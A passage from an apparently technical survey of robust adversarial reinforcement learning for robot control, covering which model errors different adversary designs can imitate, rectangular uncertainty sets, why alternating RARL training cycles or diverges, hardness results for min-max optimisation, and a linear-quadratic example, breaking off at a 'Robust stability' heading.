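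Roboticists face the same imitation problem when they fit a simulator to recordings of a real robot. *ASAP* (2025), on humanoid robots, trains a network that takes the state and action and outputs a correction to the action, so that the simulated robot follows the recorded motion. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes one network that corrects the action and another that corrects the motor torques. The torque network runs at the simulator's rate of 1,000 steps a second instead of the policy's slower rate, so it can represent more kinds of error. An adversary that acts only once per control step lacks that flexibility. Because these corrections are fitted to data, they show that added actions and torques can imitate much of the real physics, but they don't establish that the imitation is exact.

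### What a capped force cannot imitate

Designers put a cap on the adversary's force. If the cap is $F$ and the agent's own force is at most $U$, the adversary can imitate the masses between

$$\frac{m_0}{1+F/U}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{m_0}{1-F/U}$$

If the adversary's force cap $F$ is 20 percent of the agent's maximum force $U$, the disturbances cover bodies between 17 percent lighter and 25 percent heavier than the simulated one. The range extends less far on the light side because a lighter body responds more strongly to every push. Once $F\ge U$, the range has no upper limit on mass.

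The force also has to act in the right place. The simulated Hopper has six degrees of freedom: two for its position, one for its tilt and three for its joints. The adversary in RARL controls a two-dimensional force on the foot. A heavier torso generally changes all six accelerations at once, and a two-dimensional force can't reproduce six arbitrary changes, however large it is allowed to be.

Delays are harder still. If a motor carries out every command one step late, the force at step $t$ is $u_{t-1}$ instead of $u_t$, and the imitating disturbance is

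$$w_t=u_{t-1}-u_t.$$

The adversary needs the agent's previous action as an input, because it generally can't be inferred from the robot's position and speed. The cap also has to be at least $2U$, in case the agent switches from full force in one direction to full force in the other. If the cap is smaller or the adversary lacks that input, the guarantee doesn't cover the delayed robot. *QuadVerse* (2026) uses bounded corrections to the action to compensate for signal delays, friction and other motor effects in a four-legged robot. It trains them on about ten minutes of real walking, and the bound limits how large an error they can correct.

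### Errors that stay fixed and disturbances that change

If a model has the wrong mass, that error stays the same at every step, while the adversary in a disturbance game chooses a new disturbance at every step. Even if each disturbance corresponds to a plausible machine, the whole sequence may not correspond to any single one.

To describe what the adversary gains, take any uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ and write $P_s$ for the block of $P$ at state $s$. The s-rectangular extension of $\mathcal{P}$ is

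$$\mathrm{Rec}_s(\mathcal{P})=\prod_s\{P_s:P\in\mathcal{P}\}.$$

The s-rectangular extension of $\mathcal{P}$ contains every kernel whose block for each state comes from some member of $\mathcal{P}$, possibly a different member for each state. It is the smallest s-rectangular set that contains $\mathcal{P}$. The (s,a)-rectangular extension is built the same way, except that the row for each state-action pair can come from a different member. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the kernels of pendulums that weigh between 1 and 2 kilograms, both extensions also contain the kernel of a pendulum that weighs 2 kilograms on the way up and 1 kilogram on the way down.

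Suppose that $\mathcal{P}$ is compact and that the adversary may pick a new member of it at every step. Grand-Clément proves the following:

- If the adversary sees the state but not the action, a stationary policy's worst return is its worst-case return over the s-rectangular extension of $\mathcal{P}$.
- If the adversary sees both, it is the worst-case return over the (s,a)-rectangular extension.
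- In both cases, some stationary policy is optimal for the agent, even among policies with memory.

Against a stationary policy, the adversary again needs no memory and can use one fixed block for each state. But those blocks need not come from the same member of $\mathcal{P}$, so the adversary is choosing from the extension. The agent's optimal policy is then the robust optimum for the extension. If the adversary doesn't see the action, this also requires the extension to be convex.

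An example from Grand-Clément shows how much this can matter. A token starts on the left one of two squares. At each step, it lands on the left square with probability $\lambda$ and on the right square otherwise, regardless of its current square. The reward is 1 if the token stays on the same square and 0 if it changes squares. The agent has only one action, so there is no policy to choose. The uncertainty set contains every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

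If $\lambda$ is fixed, the expected reward at the first step is $\lambda$. At every later step the token stays put with probability $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$. The return is therefore

$$\lambda+9\big(\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big)=18\lambda^2-17\lambda+9,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda=17/36\approx0.47$, where it is about 4.99. An adversary that sees the token can instead set $\lambda=0$ when it is on the left and $\lambda=1$ when it is on the right. The token then changes squares at every step and the return is 0. The kernel that does this is in the rectangular extension but not in the original set. The game's answer is a valid lower bound, as the coverage rule promises, but it is useless to anyone whose $\lambda$ never changes.

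An adversary that has to commit to $\lambda$ before it sees the current square can also force a return of 0. It knows where it sent the token last time, so it alternates between 0 and 1. In general, such an adversary is weaker than one that sees the state, and the agent's optimal policy against it may have to change over time. Grand-Clément gives a four-state example with a discount factor of 1/2, in which the best stationary policy guarantees 0.3, while a policy that uses different probabilities at the first step guarantees 0.3125.

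In the commuter's problem, a changing adversary also makes learning useless. If the crew can move its barrier every night, the robust value falls from 4.29 to 2.37, which is what the commuter would get by tossing a coin each day.

Whether learning helps the commuter depends on how often the barrier can move. Suppose the commuter tosses a coin on the first morning and then always takes the road that was open the morning before. Each move makes the commuter late at most once, and early moves do the most harm because of discounting. This policy guarantees 3.56 if the crew can move the barrier once, 2.97 if twice and 2.49 if three times. With four moves the guarantee falls to 2.10, below that of the daily coin toss.

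For some uncertainty sets, the timing makes no difference. Suppose every row of the kernel is a mixture of a few unknown distributions,

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,w^i,$$

where the weights $u_{sa}(i)$ are known and each $w^i$ can be anything in its own compact set. Grand-Clément proves that if rewards don't depend on the next state, a stationary policy has the same worst-case return over this set as over its (s,a)-rectangular extension. The adversary wants each $w^i$ to favour the next states with the lowest value, and those are the same whichever state the process is leaving. One fixed choice is therefore worst everywhere.

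The token's uncertainty set has this form, with a single $w$. Its gap of 4.99 arises because the reward depends on where the token lands, so the worst $\lambda$ differs between squares. If the reward were instead 1 for starting a step on the left square, $\lambda=0$ would be worst on every square, and an adversary that could change $\lambda$ could do no more damage than one that had to keep it fixed.

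### Comparing adversaries by what they reach

The common designs differ in both respects, the kernels they can imitate and how quickly those kernels can change. A fixed wrong mass is a useful test case:

| What the adversary does | What it can reach | Does it cover a fixed wrong mass? |
|---|---|---|
| applies a new capped force at every step | the simulator's motion plus any allowed push | only if the force is large enough, acts in the right places and can depend on the action |
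| replaces the agent's action with probability $\alpha$ | mixtures that keep a share $1-\alpha$ of the simulator's own kernel | no, in a deterministic simulator |
| shifts the agent's action by a limited amount | the simulator's motion under nearby actions | some heavier bodies, but no lighter ones at full force |
| resets the simulator's parameters at every step | the rectangular extension of the listed models, and averages of its blocks | yes, if the mass is in the list |
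| sets the parameters once per episode | only the listed models | yes, if the mass is in the list |
| changes the parameters slowly | gradual paths through the listed models | yes, if the path can start at that mass |
| departs from a nominal model at most $k$ times | the nominal model with up to $k$ interruptions | no |

### Replacing or shifting the action

In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) propose the two designs that tamper with the agent's action. In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action $b$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$. In the noisy version, the robot carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$. They associate the probabilistic version with sudden shoves and the noisy version with a constant interfering force, such as extra weight.

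The probabilistic game is unusually easy to solve. Let $q(a)$ be the value of carrying out action $a$ in the current state, counting both the reward now and the discounted future. The expected value of the step is

$$(1-\alpha)\,q(a)+\alpha\,q(b).$$

Neither player's choice affects the other's term, so the agent picks the action with the highest $q$, the adversary picks the one with the lowest, and the order in which they commit doesn't matter. Tessler and colleagues prove that a deterministic stationary policy is optimal and that strong duality holds even if both players must use deterministic policies. They also prove that an alternating procedure converges. In each round, the agent finds its best response to the current adversary, and then the adversary makes a one-step improvement. With exact calculations, the error in the value shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ per round.

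In the noisy game, the value of a step is $q((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b)$, which no longer separates into a term in $a$ and a term in $b$. Tessler and colleagues prove that the agent may have to randomise. One example is a one-shot game in which actions lie between $-1$ and $1$, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the reward is the square of the action that the robot carries out. If the agent always plays $1$, the adversary plays $-1$, the robot carries out 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. No other deterministic choice does better. If the agent tosses a fair coin between $1$ and $-1$, the expected reward is $0.81+0.01b^2$, which is at least 0.81 whatever the adversary does.

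What do these games guarantee about a wrong mass? The probabilistic game solves the robust problem for the kernels

$$(1-\alpha)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)+\alpha\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,P(\cdot\mid s,b),$$

with the rewards altered in the same way. In a deterministic simulator, each of these kernels gives a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ to the state that the undisturbed simulator would reach. A heavier robot usually never reaches exactly that state. So the guarantee doesn't cover any error in the mass, however small.

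The noisy game does better. If actions are forces on a body that moves along a line, a real mass of $m$ instead of the simulated $m_0$ has the same effect as multiplying the action by $m_0/m$. When the agent pushes at full force, the adversary can reduce the action to a fraction $1-2\alpha$ of its size but can't increase it. With $\alpha=0.1$, the game therefore covers bodies up to 25 percent heavier than the simulated one, but no lighter ones. The rewards must also match. If the reward includes a penalty for effort, the game calculates it from the weakened action, while the penalty on the real robot depends on the full action. The game's return can then be higher than the real return, so it is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

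Tessler and colleagues trained neural-network versions of both on simulated robots and tested the policies, without an adversary, on robots with masses not used in training. On most of the robots, both versions beat an ordinary learner. They often did so even without any perturbation, which wouldn't happen if they only traded average return for safety. But on the InvertedPendulum, the probabilistic version did worse than the ordinary learner. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on the Hopper may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the task.

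The game's guarantee doesn't cover the new masses, so it can't explain the probabilistic version's gains on them. Tessler and colleagues suggest that this kind of training acts as implicit regularization, which keeps the policy from fitting the training conditions too closely. They also acknowledge that the approach can't handle every worst-case perturbation. The approach is attractive because the designer needs to choose only one number, $\alpha$, instead of a whole uncertainty set.

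### Keeping the parameters fixed for an episode

The direct way to represent a wrong mass is to let the adversary choose the pendulum's mass at the start of each episode and keep it fixed. This rules out mass changes in mid-swing, which are impossible for the real pendulum. If the real mass is among the adversary's choices, the coverage rule applies without extra pessimism.

The problem becomes harder to solve because the uncertainty set usually isn't rectangular, which rules out the state-by-state Bellman calculation. The agent may also need memory, as in the commuter example. A network given only the current state can't infer the mass from earlier steps, so its best worst-case return may be well below the robust value.

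### Limiting how often the adversary acts

Another option is to limit how often the adversary can depart from a nominal kernel. The "lightning does not strike twice" model allows at most $k$ departures per episode. Grand-Clément shows how to turn this into an (s,a)-rectangular problem by including the number of departures so far in the state. There is then an optimal policy that depends only on the current state and that count.

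Suppose the token's nominal kernel always sends it to the left square, so that the undisturbed return is 10. A departure sends it to the right, and the nominal kernel brings it back at the next step, so each departure removes two rewards. The adversary does best by using its $k$ departures as early as possible, which makes the return $10\times0.81^k$. One departure lowers the return to 8.1, three to 5.3 and five to 3.5. The return approaches 0, the unlimited adversary's result, only as $k$ goes to infinity.

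A disturbance budget suits rare shocks, such as gusts of wind or a sudden shove, but not a wrong constant in the model. If the model has the wrong mass for a robot, for example, the robot departs from the nominal model at every step and uses up any finite budget almost immediately.

A generalisation called k-rectangularity covers other kinds of dependence between states. Learning the real kernel's blocks at some states may narrow down the possible blocks at the rest. The set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different sets of possibilities could be left. An s-rectangular set has $k=1$, since learning one block reveals nothing about another. A budget of $K$ departures gives $k=K+1$. The agent can keep track of which set of possibilities remains, and this multiplies the number of states by at most $k$.

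Grand-Clément points out that both models require the agent to observe the adversary's past choices, whereas in an ordinary robust MDP it sees only the resulting states. A robot may well notice a shove, but it can't tell from a single slip whether the chance of slipping has risen from 5 to 10 percent. The standard k-rectangular model also assumes a finite number of steps with no state visited twice, and some simple sets are k-rectangular only for a very large $k$.

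### Limiting how fast the parameters change

A speed limit is a compromise between parameters that never change and parameters that can jump at every step. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, let the adversary move a vector of simulator parameters $\psi$ by at most $L$ per step:

$$\psi_t=\psi_{t-1}+b_t,\qquad \|b_t\|\le L.$$

The adversary can always choose $b_t=0$. A fixed wrong parameter therefore stays within its reach, provided that $\psi$ can start at that value. As $L$ grows, the game approaches the one with a free choice at every step. (GRAD, a method from 2023, puts a similar limit on attacks against actions and observations.)

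The allowed parameters now depend on the previous ones, so the robot's state alone is no longer enough for a Bellman calculation. Zouitine and colleagues add $\psi$ to the state and prove that the calculation then converges. But the resulting policy needs $\psi$ as an input, and a real robot usually can't directly measure its own friction coefficient. With $L=0$, such a policy would correspond to a commuter who knows from the start which road is open and collects 4.74, more than the robust value of 4.29.

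For agents that don't see $\psi$, Zouitine and colleagues prove only that the robust objective changes gradually over time. With rewards between 0 and 1, it changes per step by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r,$$

where $L_P$ and $L_r$ limit how much the kernel and the reward can change in one step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first factor is 9,900, while the highest possible return is 100. Even if $L_P$ is only 0.001, the bound tells us nothing after about ten steps.

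Their experiments used five simulated robots with three uncertain parameters each, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In training, $L$ was 0.001, so a parameter needed at least 1,000 steps to cross its range. They added the speed limit to RARL (here with an adversary that sets parameters) and to M2TD3, a method from 2022 that trains against the worst simulator parameters. In the table, 0 is the score of an ordinary learner, 1 is the score of M2TD3, and the agents see only the robot's state:

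| Training method | Drifting parameters, trained adversary | Fixed parameters, worst case | Fixed parameters, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with speed limit | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| RARL | −0.08 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| RARL with speed limit | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| random parameters, no adversary | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

The speed limit greatly improved the average return, and it improved the return against an adversary with the same limit. If the concern is a wrong constant, however, the relevant result is the worst case over fixed parameters. There M2TD3 gained 0.02, while the reported spreads for the two versions were 1.01 and 0.68. RARL gained more, but still less than the spread. So the speed limit removed much of the needless caution without a visible loss in the worst case, but these results don't show that it improved the worst case.

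Zouitine and colleagues also gave the agent its previous state and action, from which it might infer the parameters. With M2TD3, this lowered the overall score against drifting parameters from 2.90 to 2.10, although one would expect memory to help, as it does the commuter. The whole drop comes from one robot, the Humanoid, whose score fell from 4.02 to −1.42. The average over the other four robots rose from 2.62 to 2.98.

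## Why does alternating training miss the equilibrium?

RARL trains the agent and the adversary in turns, each against a frozen copy of the other. This procedure can miss the equilibrium even if every phase finds an exact best response. The matching game is an example. Its robust optimum plays action 1 with probability 0.732 and guarantees 0.845.

### Exact best responses

Suppose the agent starts by always playing action 1 and the adversary starts at $p=1$, which makes action 1 succeed. The players then take turns to switch to their best response:

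| Who has just moved | Agent's policy | Adversary's $p$ | Return | Agent's worst-case return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| adversary | always action 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| agent | always action 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| adversary | always action 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| agent | always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row repeats the first, so the players repeat this cycle forever. The agent only ever uses two policies, and both have a worst-case return of zero. Someone who checked the return only at the end of each agent phase would see 2, 1, 2, 1, always above the robust value, and might conclude that training was going well.

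Freezing the adversary gives the agent an ordinary MDP to solve in each phase, which it would not have if both players learned at once, as Garrido-Merchán notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026). But the agent solves that MDP for only one transition kernel, and the adversary changes the kernel in the next phase.

Players can cycle even in turn-based games, where neither needs to randomise. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, recall Condon's 1990 result that the players can cycle if both best-respond in every round or if both use policy iteration, but converge if one best-responds while the other uses policy iteration. Policy iteration evaluates the current strategy and then switches to whichever actions look better. Tessler and colleagues' procedure for the probabilistic action game is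 asymmetric in the same way. That asymmetry alone doesn't make the players converge in the matching game, because a single round of policy iteration moves the adversary from $p=1$ to $p=0$, so one of the players has to change its probabilities gradually.

### Small gradient steps

Gradient methods do change the probabilities gradually, but they can still fail if both players move at the same speed. Take the commuter whose road crew can move its barrier every night. Let $a$ be the commuter's probability of driving north minus ½, and let $b$ be the probability that the north road is open minus ½. The return is then about

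$$2.37+9.47\,ab.$$

This game is bilinear, and at its equilibrium, $a=b=0$, both players toss fair coins. If both take a gradient step at once, with step size $\eta$, and we write $s=9.47\,\eta$, the new values are

$$a'=a+sb,\qquad b'=b-sa,$$

and therefore

$$a'^2+b'^2=(1+s^2)(a^2+b^2).$$

Every step takes the pair farther from the equilibrium, in an outward spiral. If $s=0.1$, the commuter starts by driving north 60 percent of the time, and the opponent starts with a fair coin, then one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1 after about five turns and 320 steps. From then on, the pair circles at roughly that distance, and the commuter swings between almost always driving north and almost always driving south. The final policy's worst-case return can be anything from 0 to 2.37, depending on when training stops.

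Taking turns helps a little. If the crew reacts to the commuter's new value, so that $b'=b-sa'$, the quantity $a^2+sab+b^2$ never changes. The pair then circles forever at about its starting distance, and the last iterate (the policy at the end of training) still doesn't converge. But the average does. Adding up the crew's updates over $n$ steps gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}a_t=\frac{b_0-b_n}{sn}.$$

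Since $b$ stays between −½ and ½, the average of $a$ over $n$ steps is within $1/(sn)$ of zero. With $s=0.1$, the averaged policy after 1,000 steps is within 0.01 of a fair coin and guarantees at least 2.32.

Averaging works here because the return is linear in the commuter's probabilities, so the averaged policy earns the average of the individual returns. In the matching game, the return is not linear in the agent's probabilities. At $p=0.6$, always playing action 1 earns 0.750 and always playing action 2 earns 1.143, which average to 0.946, but the half-and-half policy earns only 0.933. The difference is small, but because of it the usual proof that the average approaches the equilibrium no longer holds. Averaging the agent's policies over the best-response loop also gives the half-and-half policy, which guarantees 0.667 instead of 0.845. Averaging is even harder with neural networks,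 because averaging two networks' weights usually doesn't give the average of their policies.

A look-ahead can make the last iterate converge. In the extragradient method, each player works out where a normal step would lead, measures the gradient there, and uses it to step from the original point. In the commuter's game, this multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by $1-s^2+s^4$ per step. With $s=0.1$, the distance after 100 steps is 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for plain simultaneous steps.

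Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich tried the extragradient method on games with a single state and a chance of stopping, a class that includes the matching game. The method converged in their experiments, even where the condition required by the standard proof does not hold. In 2021 they knew of no method with a proven last-iterate guarantee for this class, even with exact gradients.

### What neural networks add

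As Grand-Clément notes, the return is in general neither concave in the policy nor convex in the kernel. But if a policy is stored as a table of action probabilities, the opponent is fixed, and episodes can start in every state, then the policy is a best response whenever no small change can improve it. Neural network policies lack this guarantee, so a training phase can get stuck at a policy that isn't even a best response to the frozen opponent.

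Gradient training can also stop at a point where each player's gradient is zero but the agent is still exposed to a large loss. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives an example in which the agent picks $x$ and the adversary picks $y$, both between 0 and 1. The agent's loss is $(x-y)^2$, which the agent tries to minimise and the adversary tries to maximise. If the agent commits first, its best choice is $x=\tfrac12$, which limits its loss to ¼. If the adversary commits first, the agent can match $y$ and reduce its loss to zero. Since these losses differ, the game has no equilibrium unless the adversary randomises.

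If gradient training starts at $x=0.4$ and $y=0.5$, the adversary increases $y$ to widen the gap, and the agent increases $x$ at the same speed. The gap stays at 0.1 until $y$ reaches its upper limit of 1, and then $x$ rises to 1 as well. At $x=y=1$ both gradients vanish and the agent's loss is zero, so training appears to have converged. But a new adversary can play $y=0$ and raise the agent's loss to 1, the maximum in this game.

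Such failures are hard to avoid in general. For smooth functions that are neither convex nor concave, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis prove that deciding whether even an approximate equilibrium exists is NP-hard. They therefore consider a weaker target, an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving a distance of at most $\delta$. Such a point always exists for small enough $\delta$, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions must exist because a path with one end must have another, although following the path may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game is also in PPAD, and an efficient algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would give an efficient algorithm for every problem in the class.

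They also prove, without relying on any conjecture, that an algorithm that can only query the function's values and gradients may need exponentially many queries in the number of variables. For an approximate local minimum, the number of queries grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$. The difference arises because the two-player problem lacks a measure of progress. When a single player minimises a function, every improvement lowers its value, so the search can't return to where it has been. With two opposed players, one player's improvement undoes the other's, as in the matching game, where the return ran through 1, 0, 2, 0 and back to 1.

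The 2020 proof did not cover disturbance games, because it used constraints under which each player's choice limits the other's, whereas an agent and an adversary choose separately. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) showed that such constraints can make the problem PPAD-hard even when the objective is bilinear, so the constraints alone might have caused the difficulty.

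Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that the problem stays PPAD-hard even when every variable can range independently between 0 and 1. The obstacle had been that hardness proofs for general games make one player imitate the other, and in a zero-sum game the imitated player gains by moving away. Their proof constructs a game that combines two PPAD-hard problems. The players' choices encode a solution to a problem about circuits if they differ where they should, and a solution to the other problem if they coincide.

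These theorems concern the hardest smooth functions, and a simulated robot may produce much easier ones. But unless PPAD problems are easy, any proof that gradient training efficiently reaches even a local equilibrium has to use some structure of the game beyond smoothness.

### Slow agent, fast adversary

Tabular Markov games have such structure, and the methods that provably solve them let the adversary get close to a best response before the agent's policy changes much. In the matching game, suppose the adversary best-responds after every agent update, while the agent takes gradient steps of size 0.01 on its probability $x$ of playing action 1. The agent is then doing gradient ascent on its worst-case return, which has a single sharp peak at $x=0.732$. Starting from $x=0.5$, it reaches the peak in about 30 steps. The adversary keeps switching between $p=0$ and $p=1$ after that, but the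 agent stays close to the peak, and its worst-case return never falls below about 0.828. Smaller steps would bring that return closer to its maximum of 0.845.

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich prove a version of this for players who learn independently. Both follow the policy gradient, estimated from their own episodes, and neither sees the other's actions. There are finitely many states and actions, each policy is a table of probabilities with some random exploration mixed in, and the game has at least a fixed chance of stopping at every step. If the agent is the slow player, then for a target error $\varepsilon$,

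$$\max_\pi\min_\nu J(\pi,\nu)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min_\nu J(\pi_i,\nu)\Big]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy in episode $i$. The number of episodes $N$ is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in the size of the game. So a policy drawn at random from the whole run has a worst-case return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, in expectation. The theorem promises nothing about the last policy, or about the adversary's strategy, which the robust problem doesn't need anyway.

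The theorem requires the agent to learn very slowly. It sets the agent's step size proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the adversary's to $\varepsilon^6$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the adversary's step size is about 32,000 times the agent's. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich expect that a finer analysis would improve these rates. The number of episodes needed also depends on a mismatch coefficient, which compares how often play visits each state with how often episodes start there. If play reaches a state where no episode starts, the coefficient is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

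Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, work directly on the robust problem, with two nested loops:

1. For the current policy, find a kernel in the uncertainty set whose return is within a tolerance $\epsilon_t$ of the worst.
2. Take one gradient step on the policy against that kernel, and project the result back onto valid probabilities.
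3. Multiply the tolerance by $\gamma$ or less, and repeat.

The shrinking tolerance saves computation early on, when a rough answer is enough. It also matters for convergence, because errors in the inner loop can make the outer loop cycle. The proof uses a smoothed version of the worst-case return because the original function has kinks, like the one at 0.732, where no gradient exists.

Wang and colleagues show that the best policy found in $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ outer steps is within $\varepsilon$ of the robust optimum. For a convex rectangular set, the inner loop can also use gradient steps and needs $O(\epsilon_t^{-2})$ of them. Here too, episodes must be able to start in every state.

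The constants are enormous. For ten states, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, an inner tolerance of 0.1, and a uniform starting distribution with the largest mismatch it allows, the bound on the inner loop alone is about $6\times10^{14}$ steps. In practice, the method did better. Wang and colleagues compared it with robust value iteration, the state-by-state Bellman calculation, on random test problems, and the error fell to zero.

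Other theorems cover settings somewhat closer to neural networks. *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that a double loop converges globally for softmax policies, the form many networks use to produce action probabilities. *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021) analyses policy gradients with function approximation, which replaces the table with a formula that has fewer parameters.

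### Which assumptions RARL breaks

RARL departs from the tabular theorems on almost every point:

| What the theorems assume | What RARL does |
|---|---|
| finitely many states and actions, with a separate probability for each pair | uses continuous states and actions, and networks that share weights across states |
| an adversary that nearly best-responds before the agent moves far | gives the agent a whole phase of updates against a frozen adversary |
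| episodes that can start in every state | starts a walking robot close to one standard posture |
| a random or best policy from the whole run | returns the last policy |

The phase lengths are the easiest of these to change, because Pinto and colleagues leave the number of updates per phase as a setting for each player. If each agent phase were a single small update and each adversary phase were long, RARL would look much like the double loop, and the agent would in effect move first in a Stackelberg game. Each agent update would then need far more simulation, and the theorems would still not cover RARL's networks. RARL's loop can also lose stability even in linear systems, so the networks are not the only source of trouble.

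### Changing the adversary's reward and the critics

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (September 2026) proposes RACER, a method that keeps the alternation but tries to make each phase more useful. In the failed training runs that motivated it, an unrestrained adversary kept knocking the robot into states from which the robot couldn't recover and learned little. In a sample of 50,000 training steps, a simulated walker spent much of its time low, tilted and nearly motionless.

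The other problem lies in the critics, the networks that estimate future return. Soft actor-critic, the underlying learning algorithm, trains two of them and uses the lower estimate to avoid optimism. For estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$,

$$\min(q_0,q_1)=\frac{q_0+q_1}{2}-\frac{|q_0-q_1|}{2}.$$

If an adversary's disturbances drive the estimates 10 apart, the training target falls 5 below their mean. Large disagreements therefore turn into systematic pessimism.

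RACER first changes the adversary's reward from $-r$ to $-(r+R(s))$. The risk term $R(s)$ grows when the robot is close to failure, for example when the walker's torso drops below a height of 1.2. This penalizes the adversary for keeping the robot in danger. On the walker, the change raised returns compared with an adversary that ignored risk. An adversary that pushed harder in risky states lowered them. RACER also adds a penalty to the critics' training loss, proportional to $(q_0-q_1)^2$ divided by the typical size of the estimates.

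The new reward makes the game non-zero-sum, because the agent still maximises $r$ and the two rewards no longer cancel. The game's equilibrium therefore need not be the robust optimum for the reachable set. An adversary that holds back when the robot is about to fall also gives the robot less practice at recovering.

RACER's developers tested each trained agent by freezing it and training a new adversary against it. The table gives mean returns and standard deviations over five runs. RACER builds on QARL, an earlier adversarial method.

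| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 257.7 ± 50.3 | 253.5 ± 46.6 | 299.9 ± 46.7 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153.4 ± 111.5 | 145.3 ± 196.2 | 190.1 ± 190.7 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268.1 ± 52.0 | 292.9 ± 42.1 | 310.1 ± 27.0 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

RACER has the highest mean on all four tasks, but with five runs each, none of its leads over RARL or QARL reaches two standard errors. On Hopper-Stand, its standard deviation is as large as its mean, which seems inconsistent with the paper's claim of low sensitivity to initialisation.

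The evidence for the critic penalty is also uneven. In a separate comparison, a penalty weight of $10^{-3}$ gave lower scores than no penalty on all four tasks, while weights of $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ gave higher ones. A real effect would be unlikely to disappear only at the middle weight, so some of these differences are probably noise. RACER uses $10^{-4}$, the weight that scored best on these four tasks.

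## What does the linear-quadratic case show?

RARL's training loop can fail even without neural networks, local optima or randomised strategies. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020) showed this in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* for a linear system with quadratic costs, a standard model in control engineering. The equilibrium of this game has an exact formula, so we know where training should end up. They started the loop from controllers that kept the system stable, but training made the system unstable, even with exact gradients and tiny steps.

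### The game and its only stationary point

The state $x_t$ measures how far the system is from where it should be. It changes according to

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the agent's control and $w_t$ is the adversary's disturbance. In this section the agent minimises a cost and the adversary maximises it:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_u u_t-w_t^\top R_w w_t\big).$$

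The objective penalizes the agent for deviations and effort. It also penalizes the adversary for its disturbances, at a rate set by $R_w$, instead of capping their force, as in H-infinity control. Under standard conditions, both equilibrium strategies are linear, $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so training only has to find the gains $K$ and $L$ (matrices, in general).

Let $x_0^\top P^*x_0$ be the equilibrium cost. If the agent uses its equilibrium gain $K^*$, no disturbance can raise the cost above this value. Moving the adversary's payment to the other side gives

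$$\sum_t\big(x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top R_u u_t\big)\ \le\ x_0^\top P^*x_0+\sum_t w_t^\top R_w w_t.$$

Under the equilibrium controller, the agent's own cost is at most a fixed amount plus the game's penalty for whatever disturbance occurs, even if the disturbance is nonlinear. No other controller guarantees a lower fixed amount on average over starting states, so the equilibrium controller is worst-case optimal in this sense.

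The main example of Zhang and colleagues has a one-dimensional state, with $A=2.7$, $B=-0.45$, $C=-0.15$, $Q=1$, $R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. Left alone, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 at every step. With both players acting, the factor is

$$c=A-BK-CL=2.7+0.45K+0.15L,$$

and the system is stable if $c$ lies between $-1$ and 1. Starting from $x_0=1$, the total cost is then

$$P=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-c^2}.$$

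Setting the derivatives with respect to $K$ and $L$ to zero gives two equations:

$$(R_u+B^2P)K=BP(A-CL),\qquad (R_w-C^2P)L=-CP(A-BK).$$

Solving them for $K$ and $L$ and substituting the results into the formula for $P$ gives the quadratic $0.1916P^2-6.4816P-1=0$, whose roots are 33.97 and $-0.15$. The first root gives the equilibrium pair, $K^*=-5.4957$ and $L^*=0.8834$, with $c=0.36$. The second gives $c=2.78$, so the state grows without bound and the formula for $P$ does not apply. The game therefore has exactly one stationary point among the stable pairs.

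In higher dimensions the cost is in general neither convex in $K$ nor concave in $L$, but under standard conditions every stationary point is still an equilibrium. Gradient training therefore can't stop at an exploitable point, although it can in the game with the squared loss $(x-y)^2$. In the linear-quadratic game, training can fail only by not converging to a stationary point.

### Robust stability

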